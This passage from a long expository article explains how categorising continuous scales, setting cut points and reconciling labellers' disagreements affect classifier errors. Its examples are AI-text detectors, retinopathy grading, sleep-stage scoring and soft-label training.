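(The formula holds for up to 20 classes, if readings below 0 or above 100 go into the end classes.)

The label also leaves out differences within each class. Values spread evenly over a class of width w have a standard deviation of w/√12. The last column of the table combines both problems. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) error from using the midpoint of the reported class as an estimate of the true value.

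| Equal classes | Cases in the wrong class | Spread hidden inside a class | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 47.5% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| None (the reading itself) | – | – | 2.9 |

Dividing a 100-point scale into ten classes produces nine times as many wrong labels as dividing it into two, but the labels show the true value much more precisely. A wrong label among ten classes is off by only one narrow class, while even a correct label among two leaves a range of 50 points. Error rates are therefore not comparable between classifiers with different numbers of classes, and a developer can make almost any classifier look more accurate by merging neighbouring classes.

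Adding classes helps little once they are about as narrow as the measurement error. Going from ten classes to twenty more than doubles the wrong labels and improves the estimate only from 4.0 to 3.2. Altman and Royston, who would rather not categorise at all, generally prefer several groups to two and note that the loss with four or five can be quite small. For a normal distribution cut into groups of equal size, the labels keep 64% of the information with two groups, 79% with three, 86% with four and 90% with five, if the analyst replaces each label with its group's average.

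### Where to put the cuts

Each cut misplaces 2.5% of cases only if the cases are spread evenly. More generally, when the noise is small, the share misplaced is about the density of cases at the cut point multiplied by the average size of the error. In the worked example, the density at 0 is about 0.40 and the average error size is about 0.80s, which multiply to give the s/π found earlier.

A cut in a sparsely populated part of the scale therefore produces fewer wrong labels. Suppose the noise in the worked example is 0.1. If the designer moves the cut point and the threshold from 0 to 1.28, so that only the most severe 10% of cases count as positive, the error rate falls from 3.2% to about 1.4%. But the classifier now misses about 6% of the positive cases instead of 3%, because the remaining errors fall on a much smaller group. The label also becomes less informative, keeping only 34% of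 the information about severity. The designer could avoid this trade-off only if the population had a real gap between two groups.

In medicine, the cut often comes from convention. Altman and Royston list recognised limits, such as a body mass index of 25 for "overweight", and the round numbers that researchers tend to use for age. Other researchers copy the cut point of an earlier study or use the median of their own sample. Because the median changes from sample to sample, studies that cut there are hard to compare. A conventional number at least gives everyone the same definition, whereas experts who judge by eye cut the same scale at different points.

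The only method Altman and Royston reject outright is trying many cut points and keeping the one with the most convincing result. This "optimal" cut exaggerates the difference between the groups, often makes a chance pattern look significant, and seldom recurs in new data. A review of the S-phase fraction, a breast cancer marker that measures the share of tumour cells copying their DNA, found 19 different cut points in the literature. Researchers had used some of them only because they gave the best result in a single dataset.

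### Texts that fit neither label

All of this assumes that every case has a position on one scale. AI-text detectors show what happens when that assumption fails. Schools and publishers use detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin to find out whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The detectors do well when the whole text came from one or the other. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors in 2026, and The Decoder describes their accuracy on plain AI-generated text as near-perfect.

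Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by AI, so neither "human" nor "AI" describes them accurately. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to the user's own text rather than for a new one. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tried 14 tools, and none of them correctly classified all the AI-generated documents that had been manually edited or machine-paraphrased.

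When the only labels are "human" and "AI", a detector's error rate on human writing polished by AI depends on which label is considered correct. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts and ran two detectors on the results. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as AI. That is a miss rate of 19.9% if polished abstracts count as AI, or a false-alarm rate of 80.1% if they count as human because a person wrote the originals. GPTZero's corresponding rates were 51.5% and 48.5%.

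When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of polished abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%. Neither detector flagged any unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so they weren't flagging everything. They were detecting a model's wording, which doesn't show who did the thinking. The experiment does not show how they treat text that was only checked for grammar, because the prompt asked for at least some changes and did not limit them to grammar.

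The two labels also leave out human editing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others lower, which suggests the scores partly reflect how polished the language is.

A study published in June 2026 in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* tested four detectors on 160 academic papers to measure how they treat mixed texts. There were 40 papers of each of four kinds. The human papers were graduate theses from before the release of ChatGPT. The hybrid papers combined human sections with sections by GPT-4o, which made up between 32% and 63% of the text. The "humanised" papers were the same hybrid papers after the researchers had used a prompt to make the AI sections sound more like student writing. The fully AI papers came from GPT-4o's Deep Research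 tool. The table gives the average percentage of AI text that each detector reported.

| Kind of paper | True share | Pangram | Turnitin | Copyleaks | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Hybrid | 46.3% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Humanised | 44.8% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Fully AI | 100% | 85.7% | 0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |

Pangram's averages for the mixed papers were close to the truth. The other three detectors reported too little AI text in the mixed papers and even less in the fully AI papers. The study's explanation is that the fully AI papers were written by Deep Research, the most advanced tool available at the time, so they differed from the mixed papers in more than the amount of AI text.

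The averages in Turnitin's column leave out papers that scored between 0% and 20%, which are marked with an asterisk. This excludes 19 of the 40 fully AI papers, and the other 21 all scored 0%. It also excludes seven hybrid papers. Since those seven scored below 20%, Turnitin's average over all 40 hybrid papers must have been between 28% and 32%, not the listed 33.9%.

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* reports that Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of the 40 hybrid papers. But Pangram's lowest score was 31%, so it found some AI text in all 40. The 37 are probably the papers that scored between 32.1% and 63.1%, the range the study accepted as correct for the whole group. Under that rule, a score of 60% would count as correct even for a paper that is only 35% machine-written.

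Other evidence on Turnitin comes from a test with 81 essays, which found that detectors may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavier use (Times Higher Education, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026).

### Adding "mixed" or "none of these"

A designer can add a third label, such as "mixed", and several detectors now have one. But somebody still has to decide what a mixed verdict means. In Epoch AI's test, models imitated the style of particular authors. Pangram missed 10.1% of these texts if "mixed" counts as a miss, but 6.1% if it counts as a detection. For GPTZero the figures are 10.8% and 8.8%.

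The third label may also go almost unused. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector that classifies scientific papers as "human-written", "AI-polished" or "AI-generated". The detector classified at most 1.1% of passages from recent papers as AI-polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. It would be surprising if scientists generated text with language models so much more often than they polished it, given how many requests to ChatGPT are for editing. The developers now merge "AI-polished" with "human-written" in their public demonstration.

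The label "mixed" covers texts with little in common. Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, so each word has one author and counting words gives the model's share. In the second, a model paraphrases a paragraph that a person wrote. Even if the model replaces every word, the ideas are still the person's, so no word count gives the right share.

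The first kind is also difficult. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 1,445 texts that people wrote together with a model. In almost half of them, the stretches by a single author averaged three sentences or less. The best method for telling the stretches apart scored 0.52 for agreement with the true authorship, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Intermediate cases can also be harder to classify than those at either end. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) gradually turned human documents into AI text, with nine successive versions of each. Detectors often did worse on the intermediate versions than on the human originals or the heavily edited final ones. Part of the reason may be that a middle category can be confused with the category on either side, such as "clear" and "cloudy" in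 the Mount Fuji images. But the results also depended on the type of edit and the order of earlier revisions, not only on the proportion of AI text.

A "none of these" label is for cases that the designer did not foresee or chose not to judge. These cases may have nothing in common except that they don't fit the other labels, which gives a classifier little to learn from. The label works better as a list of exclusions that a simple rule can check first, such as texts under 100 words or in an unsupported language. Cases that are not on the list will still turn up in use.

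### A score, ordered classes or several labels

Instead of adding labels one at a time, a designer can change the form of the output. EditLens, the system of Thai and colleagues, returns a continuous score for the amount of AI editing. To train it, they had models edit human texts, measured the distance between each original and its edited version, and taught EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone. Three experienced readers compared pairs of edited texts, and their judgments of which text contained more AI editing agreed moderately well with the measured distances. Pangram's own scores, by contrast, clustered near 0 and 1 even for lightly polished texts. (Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, the company behind Pangram.)

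A continuous score lets users with different rules choose their own thresholds. In one version of EditLens, a threshold of 0.039 separated human texts from texts with any AI involvement with 93.8% accuracy. A teacher who allows AI editing could set the threshold at 0.960, which separated fully AI-generated texts from all others with 96.4% accuracy.

But a single number still combines different things. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split the amount of editing into its scope (the share of words affected) and its intensity (how much the affected words changed), so that

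overall editing = scope × intensity.

Multiplying the share of words changed by the intensity of the changes gives 0.16 both for a text with 80% of its words changed at an intensity of 0.2 and for one with 20% changed at 0.8. The first text might have had its style smoothed throughout, while the second had a fifth of its content rewritten. A user who sees only the combined score can't tell these edits apart. One detector estimates both quantities for every word, yet its combined score ranks different edits of the same text almost exactly as EditLens does, agreeing on at least 97.9% of pairs.

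A precise-looking number may also measure the wrong thing. Some researchers estimate a person's contribution by how well their prompt predicts the final text. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, raised this score by having the model copy a few random ID codes from the prompt into its answer. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt, so they raise the score a great deal. With the codes added, a request that contained only a title scored as more human than one that supplied the article's main ideas. The same articles could average 85% human or 15% human, depending only on which prompt was on record.

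Ordered classes are a compromise between a continuous score and unordered labels. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. The order shows that mistaking "low" for "high" is less serious than mistaking "human" for "fully AI". Researchers still have to choose the cut points, and moving the threshold between the two middle classes changes how many texts fall into each. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the output of one EditLens model into three zones at 0.16 and 0.63.

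Ordered classes also require everyone to agree on the order. HART, a dataset that *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) uses for testing, avoids this by giving each text two labels, one for who wrote the draft and one for whether a later revision made the wording more like a machine's or a person's. The four resulting types are unedited human text, human drafts that AI refined, AI drafts with humanised wording, and unedited AI text. A university that permits AI polishing but not AI drafting would accept the first two types. A magazine that cares only about how the prose reads might accept the first and third. No single cut point on a scale with the four types in a fixed order could satisfy both institutions, but two separate labels can.

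Each extra label adds its own errors. If a detector answers each of the two questions correctly 90% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, it gets both right for 81% of texts. The finished text may also not contain the answer to the question about the draft. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through commercial software that disguises machine writing, and both detectors then missed at least 96% of them. The researchers recommend that institutions also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation, which can show how someone produced a text when its wording no longer does.

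## Labelling cases and reading the labellers' disagreement

Once a designer has fixed the categories, people sort examples into them. A classifier learns from these labels, and developers count its errors against them. Two labellers may give the same case different labels because the case is borderline, because one of them misread the image, or because they put the cut point in different places. Sharper images would reduce misreadings but would not make labellers agree on a cut point.

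### Noise and differing cut points

Suppose that two people judge the cases in the worked example instead of a classifier. Each forms an impression of the severity x that is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and answers "positive" if the impression is above 0. Their errors are independent, and neither person leans towards one answer. Their impressions have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. The wedge argument that gave the Bayes error also gives the share of cases on which their labels differ:

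arccos(0.8) / π = 20.5%.

Another two people perceive the severity exactly, but one sets the cutoff at 0 and the other at 0.5. They disagree about every case between 0 and 0.5 and no others. Their disagreements make up Φ(0.5) − Φ(0), or 19.1%, of cases.

A developer who saw only these two rates could not tell what was wrong with either pair. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is 0.59 for the noisy pair and 0.62 for the exact pair, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

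Rankings distinguish the noisy pair of labellers from the exact pair. If the developer shows both labellers in a pair the same two random cases and asks which is more severe, the noisy pair give opposite answers 20.5% of the time, while the exact pair always agree. The table also includes a pair with both problems and a pair whose noise is in the photograph they both look at.

| Two labellers | Different labels | Only the first says "positive" | Only the second says "positive" | Opposite rankings of two random cases |
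|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise of 0.5, both cut at 0 | 20.5% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| No noise, cuts at 0 and 0.5 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate noise of 0.5, cuts at 0 and 0.5 | 24.4% | 20.8% | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| Shared noise of 0.5, both cut at 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The direction of the disagreements is also a clue. If one person calls nearly all the disputed cases positive, that person has the lower cut point. But the labels alone don't show how much noise there is too. Adding a difference in cut points to the noisy pair raises their disagreement only from 20.5% to 24.4%, because they already disagreed on many of the cases between the two cuts.

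The labellers in the last row never disagree because both see the same misleading picture, but they are both wrong about 14.8% of cases. Agreement between labellers therefore doesn't show that they are right.

### Eight experts and 34 retinas

In retinopathy of prematurity, the blood vessels of a premature baby's retina grow abnormally, sometimes until the child goes blind. Doctors call it "plus disease" when the vessels at the back of the eye are clearly too wide and twisted, and "pre-plus" when the changes are milder. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* notes that plus disease contributes directly to the decision to treat with a laser or an injection into the eye.

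Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), asked eight experts to classify one set of 100 images and another of 34 as normal, pre-plus or plus. All eight had more than ten years of experience with the disease. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises confusing neighbouring grades less than confusing normal with plus. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.30. Each image also had a reference diagnosis, based on three other gradings and an examination of the baby. The experts matched it on 80% to 94% of the 100 images but on only 29% to 79% of the 34.

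When the researchers ordered the images by average grade, they found that each expert was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, as if each had their own cut points for pre-plus and plus.

That order came from the same grades it was supposed to explain, so it is weak evidence that the experts perceived severity alike. Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested this separately in a companion paper. Six experts classified the images and also compared them in pairs, choosing the one with more severe disease. The researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players from game results. On the 34 images, the experts' classifications had a mean weighted kappa of only 0.27, but their rankings had a mean correlation of 0.84.

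Kappa and correlation are different scales, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.84 looks larger than it is. The worked example gives a rough conversion, in which two labellers whose impressions correlate at 0.84 and who both cut at 0 would have a kappa of about 0.63. The experts' kappa was less than half of that, which suggests that they cut in different places. Some of the remaining gap may arise because an image's rank combines several comparisons, which averages out some of the noise that affects a single label.

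People without the experts' training also ranked the cases in much the same order. Experts and other graders, two of whom were not doctors, both ranked the larger set, and the rankings correlated at 0.97 on average.

The cut points also move over time. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in a third paper under the same title, compared the grades experts gave the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The average grade was higher in 2016 for 30 of the images, though the order of severity had hardly changed (the two rankings correlated at 0.94). The two groups of experts may have differed in other ways, but most likely specialists had begun to diagnose plus disease earlier. A classifier that had learned the 2007 standard perfectly would appear to miss cases if tested against the 2016 labels.

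### A severity scale for the same disease

The *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021), a consensus statement by 34 experts from 17 countries, revised the official description of the disease to include a continuous spectrum from normal vessels to plus disease.

Researchers have since built or tested several ways to measure where an eye lies on that spectrum. One program, from the research project behind the 2016 papers, scores an image from 1 (no disease) to 9 (severe). According to the review *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, later studies found the score corresponds to other signs of severity, such as the stage of the disease and its location in the eye.

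Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024), in *P Score*, gave doctors nine reference photographs in order of severity instead of a program. Thirty ophthalmologists graded 150 images both as normal, pre-plus or plus and by choosing the closest reference photograph, with a week between the two gradings. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with the three categories and 0.75 with the photographs.

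The photographs give everybody the same anchors, but part of this gain may come from having nine grades instead of three. Coarse labels discard information, so in the worked example the noisy pair's impressions correlate at 0.8 but their labels correlate at only 0.59. Binenbaum and colleagues recommend the P score for recording changes in an eye and for communicating between doctors, but not yet as a replacement for the plus diagnosis in treatment decisions. Using it for those decisions would still require someone to choose the photograph at which treatment should start.

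A severity score can also bring experts' cut points closer together. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* (2024), Coyner, Young and colleagues asked 11 experts to diagnose 150 eye examinations, then to repeat the task a month later with the program's score shown. Their mean kappa against a reference diagnosis rose from 0.69 to 0.81. No comparison group repeated the task without the score, so practice may have contributed. The score and the reference diagnosis also come from the same research project, so the experts may partly have adopted that project's cut point. That would still make treatment more uniform, which is useful if the cut point is good.

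### Twelve readings of one night

Sleep laboratories record a patient's brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity overnight. A technician then divides the night into 30-second epochs and assigns each one to a stage: wake, N1 (the lightest sleep), N2, N3 (the deepest) or REM (rapid eye movement). Sleep deepens gradually from N1 to N3, while REM is a different state with its own signs.

For *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2022), Bakker, Ross and colleagues collected 95 recordings that several technicians had scored independently. The average share of epochs on which all scorers agreed on the stage fell as the number of scorers rose.

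| Recordings | Scorers per recording | Epochs with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 46% |
| 15 | 9 | 38% |
| 10 | 12 | 32% |

They also calculated full agreement for every smaller group of scorers and fitted a curve. With x scorers, the percentage of epochs with full agreement is close to

98 · x^(−0.44).

This gives 72% for two scorers and 33% for twelve. Bakker and colleagues extend the curve to 24 scorers, where it falls below 25%, and conclude that most epochs are ambiguous. They recommend reporting a probability for each stage instead of a single stage. (Most of the authors work for Philips, which makes the scoring software that the paper tests.)

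One dissenting vote breaks unanimity, so adding labellers can lower the share of cases with full agreement but never raise it. This is true even if every disagreement is a careless mistake. In the worked example, labellers with a noise of 0.5 are each right 85% of the time, but full agreement falls from 80% with two labellers to 43% with twelve.

The shape of the curve is better evidence than its height. If no epoch were ambiguous and scorers made random mistakes at the same rate on every epoch, two scorers who agreed on about 72% of epochs would each be wrong 15% of the time. Twelve such scorers would all agree on only 0.85¹², or 14%, of epochs. The actual figure is 32%, more than twice as high. Random mistakes alone can't explain that, so the disagreements must be concentrated in certain epochs while others are easy for everybody.

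Differing cut points between scorers also concentrate disputes in intermediate epochs. In *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep*, Anderer, Ross and colleagues (2023) found systematic differences between 12 technicians who had scored the same ten recordings. Of the 66 pairs of scorers, 27 differed significantly in how much N3 sleep they found, at a level where chance would produce fewer than one such pair. For one 76-year-old man, the scorers' totals ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes for N1 and from zero to 67 minutes for N3.

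Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, had ten scorers from seven sleep centres score 50 recordings under the same rules. Three centres supplied two scorers each, and these pairs agreed more than any others, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.85. The lowest kappa between any two scorers was 0.58. Unclear signals alone would cause as much disagreement within a centre as between centres, so the disagreement seems to come partly from each centre applying the rules in its own way.

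The ten scorers agreed fully on 48% of epochs, whereas the fitted curve predicts 36%. The curve describes how agreement declined in Bakker and colleagues' recordings, but its numbers don't apply to every group of patients and scorers. Even among the ten recordings with 12 scorers, the exponent varied from −0.31 to −0.74.

Agreement was also lower in recordings where the sleeper changed stage more often. This is a correlation across 50 people, many of whom had disturbed breathing, so it doesn't prove that the scorers disagreed at the transitions themselves. But recordings with more transitions between two stages, such as N2 and N3, also had more epochs on which scorers were split between them. This would happen if epochs during a transition contain signs of both stages. Agreement was highest for REM (kappa 0.86) and lowest for N1 (0.41), the brief stage between waking and N2. All ten scorers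 chose N1 for only 141 epochs, or 0.3% of all epochs.

### The same mountain three months later

Comparing two labellers doesn't show how consistent each one is. That requires the same person to label the same cases twice. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, describe such a test with webcam images from the Mount Fuji project. The annotator whose labels served as the reference labelled 232 images in May 2025 and again in August, and 54% of the labels changed.

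That figure includes more than changes of mind about visibility. Only 161 of the images received one of the project's four visibility classes both times. The reference labels from May had no option for unusable images, so the annotator probably marked the other 71 as unusable in August. If so, the annotator moved about a third of the 161 to a different visibility class.

Most of these changes were small. Of the 161 images, 94% stayed within one class of their original label, and 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good (perfect or clear) and poor (cloudy or obscured). Two labels drawn at random from four equally common classes would be within one class of each other only 62.5% of the time. The annotator therefore had a fairly stable sense of how visible the mountain was, but not of where each class ended.

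The project also paid students to label images, some of which the reference annotator had already classified. Their labels matched the reference exactly in 49.1% of cases, were within one class of it in 95.4%, and agreed with it on the good/poor division in 90.2%. When the reference label was "cloudy", the students answered "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" 21%. Every student with more than 30 such votes showed this pattern, so the reference annotator apparently required more cloud than they did before calling the mountain obscured.

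Accuracy figures cannot show whether the students' labels or the reference labels were right, because a classifier trained on either set would look poor when tested on the other. Bible and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask people to estimate visibility from 0 to 100, with example images as a guide, and derive the classes from those estimates. The designer could then move a cut point without having the images relabelled.

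### Disagreement without ambiguity

A case is ambiguous if careful, well-instructed people who want the same thing from the label still disagree about it. We can't assume that the labellers in any of the three studies fit this description.

Carelessness is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because careless labellers should also get obvious cases wrong. The Fuji students took only three or four seconds per image, but 95% of their labels were within one class of the reference, which random clicking would not have achieved. Labels from the fastest session, with a median of 1.8 seconds per image, matched the reference more often (59%) than labels from the slower sessions that ran without technical trouble. That session had only two labellers, a practised student and the person running the sessions, so it shows that people can label quickly without being careless, but not that speed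 improves agreement.

Labelling instructions can cause disagreement even when the image is unambiguous. The Fuji rules defined "cloudy" as "substantial cloud overlap" and "obscured" as "mostly or completely hidden", so a mountain that is 60% covered fits both. Two labellers may agree on how much of the mountain is covered and still choose different labels. A rule that set the boundary at half covered would resolve the disagreement.

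Labellers may also use criteria that aren't in the instructions. The published definition of plus disease refers to the width of the veins and the twisting of the arteries, but *Expert diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity* (2016) raises the possibility that experts deviate from this definition. In *SmartPlus*, Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues (2025) found that vessel density, which is not an official criterion, helped predict four experts' grades. They suspect it influenced the experts unintentionally.

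Disagreement that comes from differing values is harder to remove. Two moderators may both understand a request for lock-picking instructions, but one is thinking of burglars and the other of people who have locked themselves out. More information about the request may not settle their disagreement, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, a doctor who fears a missed case more than an unnecessary treatment has a reason to diagnose plus disease earlier, but on a chart of labels this looks the same as an arbitrary habit.

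This also limits the ranking test. If labellers rank cases alike but label them differently, their cut points differ, but the developer has to ask them whether the reason is local custom, the wording of the rules or a considered view about risk. If labellers rank cases differently, they may be noisy or they may be using different criteria. For example, one moderator may consistently rank requests by how likely harm is and another by how bad it would be. The developer can tell these explanations apart by repeating the task, because noisy labellers contradict their earlier answers much more than consistent ones do.

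Some disputes will remain after these checks. Theories of vagueness differ on whether a label on a disputed case can be wrong, but a developer still has to record something.

### Majority votes and adjudication

The usual solution is to record the label that most labellers chose. This works well against independent noise. In the worked example, one labeller with a noise of 0.5 mislabels about 14.8% of cases, while the majority vote of three such labellers mislabels about 10.3%.

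Majority voting works much less well against differences in cut points. If three people perceive the severity exactly but cut at 0, 0.5 and 1, the majority answers "positive" whenever the severity is above 0.5. With any odd number of exact labellers, the majority label is always that of the labeller with the middle cut point. If the official cut point is 0, the three-person vote is wrong in about 19.1% of cases. Recruiting more people with the same spread of cut points doesn't reduce this error, although the votes may look more authoritative.

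A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. Anderer and colleagues show an epoch that seven scorers called N2, four N1 and one wake. The majority label is N2, as it would be if all 12 had agreed. Over a whole night, such votes can distort the totals. If a third of the scorers choose N1 in each of 100 epochs and the rest choose N2, the majority record contains no N1, while the average scorer found 33 epochs of it. For the 76-year-old man, the majority record contained 62 minutes of N1, while the 12 scorers averaged 78.

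When labellers tie, the rule that decides the label may have nothing to do with the case. Nikkonen and colleagues had ten scorers and broke ties with an order of stages that they describe as arbitrary. Bakker and colleagues gave more weight to scorers who agreed more with the rest of the group, which avoids an arbitrary order but favours whoever has the most typical cut point.

Comparing labellers with the majority also makes them look more accurate than they are, because each labeller helped to form that majority. In the worked example, each of the three noisy labellers agrees with the majority on 90% of cases but with the truth on only 85%. In the study by Sharafi and colleagues, the experts' kappas were 0.42 to 0.63 with one another but 0.61 to 0.80 with the reference diagnosis they had produced together. Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each scorer with a majority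 of the others.

Adjudication adds a second look at disputed cases, either after a vote or instead of one. Sharafi and colleagues had four experts grade 76 images independently and then discuss as a group the ones they disagreed on. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a twisted vessel that one expert missed, but it covers only the cases in dispute. If two noisy labellers in the worked example send every disagreement to an adjudicator who is always right, 4.5% of all labels are still wrong because both labellers made the same mistake. With three labellers, the remaining error is 1.6%, but the adjudicator has to examine 31% of cases instead of 20%.

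Labellers whose cut points differ can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. The group then has to choose between two standards, and the more senior or more persistent member may prevail. Adjudicators who choose case by case may also apply different standards from one day to the next. Labels are more consistent if the group settles the cut point once, writes it down with example images on either side, and sends the labellers back to the disputed cases. Keeping the original votes is easy, and it lets developers see later which labels were unanimous and, if they wish, train on the vote shares instead of the winning label.

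## Training and scoring when cases lie between classes

Suppose 100 people read a comment and 60 call it toxic. If a developer records only the majority label, the classifier gets the same label it would have if all 100 had agreed. The developer can instead keep the vote shares by recording a soft label of 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. The choice affects both what the classifier learns and its test scores.

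### What each label rewards

Most classifiers learn by adjusting their internal settings to reduce a loss, a number that grows as their outputs move away from the recorded labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the classifier gives the comment a probability q of being toxic, then

hard-label loss = −ln q

soft-label loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of "toxic" | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
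|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as q approaches 100%, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. The soft-label loss is lowest at q = 60%, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero.

Some real splits are even closer. In natural language inference, people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, give an example in which the first sentence describes "a black and white dog" running through shallow water and the second says that two dogs are running through water. Of 100 people, 44 said that the second sentence follows, 42 that it contradicts the first, and 14 that it does neither. Using only the majority label means treating "follows" as certain on the basis of a two-vote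 lead.

The problem comes from taking the majority vote, not from using hard labels. If a training set contains many similar comments and each is labelled by one random reader, about 60% of the labels will be "toxic", and the average hard-label loss will equal the soft-label loss above. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested this and found that, with many votes per case, hard labels drawn at random from the votes worked as well as soft labels. The gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.019 with either method and 0.082 with majority labels. With only a few labellers per case, the randomly drawn labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons.

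In the worked example, 57% of cases with a reading of 0.1 are positive. A classifier trained on enough individual cases gives this reading a 57% probability of being positive. One trained on the majority label for each reading gives every reading above 0 a probability of 100%. Both classifiers switch labels at 0, so they have the same error rate of 14.8%. Soft labels should therefore improve a classifier's probabilities more reliably than its accuracy. They can still raise accuracy when data are scarce, because a share of 57% shows that the decision boundary is close, while a hard label shows only which side the case is on.

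### What soft labels improve in practice

Experiments with human votes mix ambiguity with labellers' mistakes. Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, avoided this by generating 15,000 images of red, green and blue circles and ellipses. Of these, 40% belonged to one of six classes, and the rest blended the colours or shapes of different classes. The researchers had chosen the blends, so they knew the correct soft labels exactly. A network trained on soft labels got 91% of the test images right, compared with 82% for one trained on hard labels. Its average KL divergence from the true blend was 0.04 instead of 0.41. (KL divergence is the soft-label loss minus the lowest value that loss could take, so it is 0 when the probabilities match the soft label.)

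Grossmann and colleagues also used 7,240 images of mouse bone with about 15 votes each. Accuracy rose from 62% to 69%, but the gain is uncertain because accuracy varied so much across the three random splits of the data.

CIFAR-10H is the best-known collection of votes on photographs. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. They trained eight types of network on the vote shares, known as soft labels, and compared them with the same types trained on the standard labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the photographs least like those in training. The loss against the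 standard labels fell by 29% and 38% respectively.

New votes can also correct wrong labels, which may account for some of such a gain. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They used handwritten digits and synthetic ones that a neural network made by blending two digits. About six annotators per image said whether it showed each digit from 0 to 9, and they could answer "unsure". Their majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

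The researchers then trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and tested every version against the new majority labels. The table shows the range of gains in percentage points across the three networks.

| Test images | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
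| Handwritten, annotators split | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators split | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting labels produced most of the improvement on synthetic images that people agreed about, but soft labels contributed at least as much as correction on disputed ones. Many of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs.

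The synthetic images came with soft labels from another network, which allowed a comparison with human uncertainty. After training on these labels, the most capable of the three networks matched the model-generated label on 88% of disputed images, but matched the label most people chose on only 56%. Its KL divergence from the human votes was 1.61, compared with 0.91 after training on majority labels and 0.48 after training on human soft labels. A developer who uses one model's soft labels to train another should therefore check them against human votes first. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that their result concerns simple digits, small networks and one way of generating labels.

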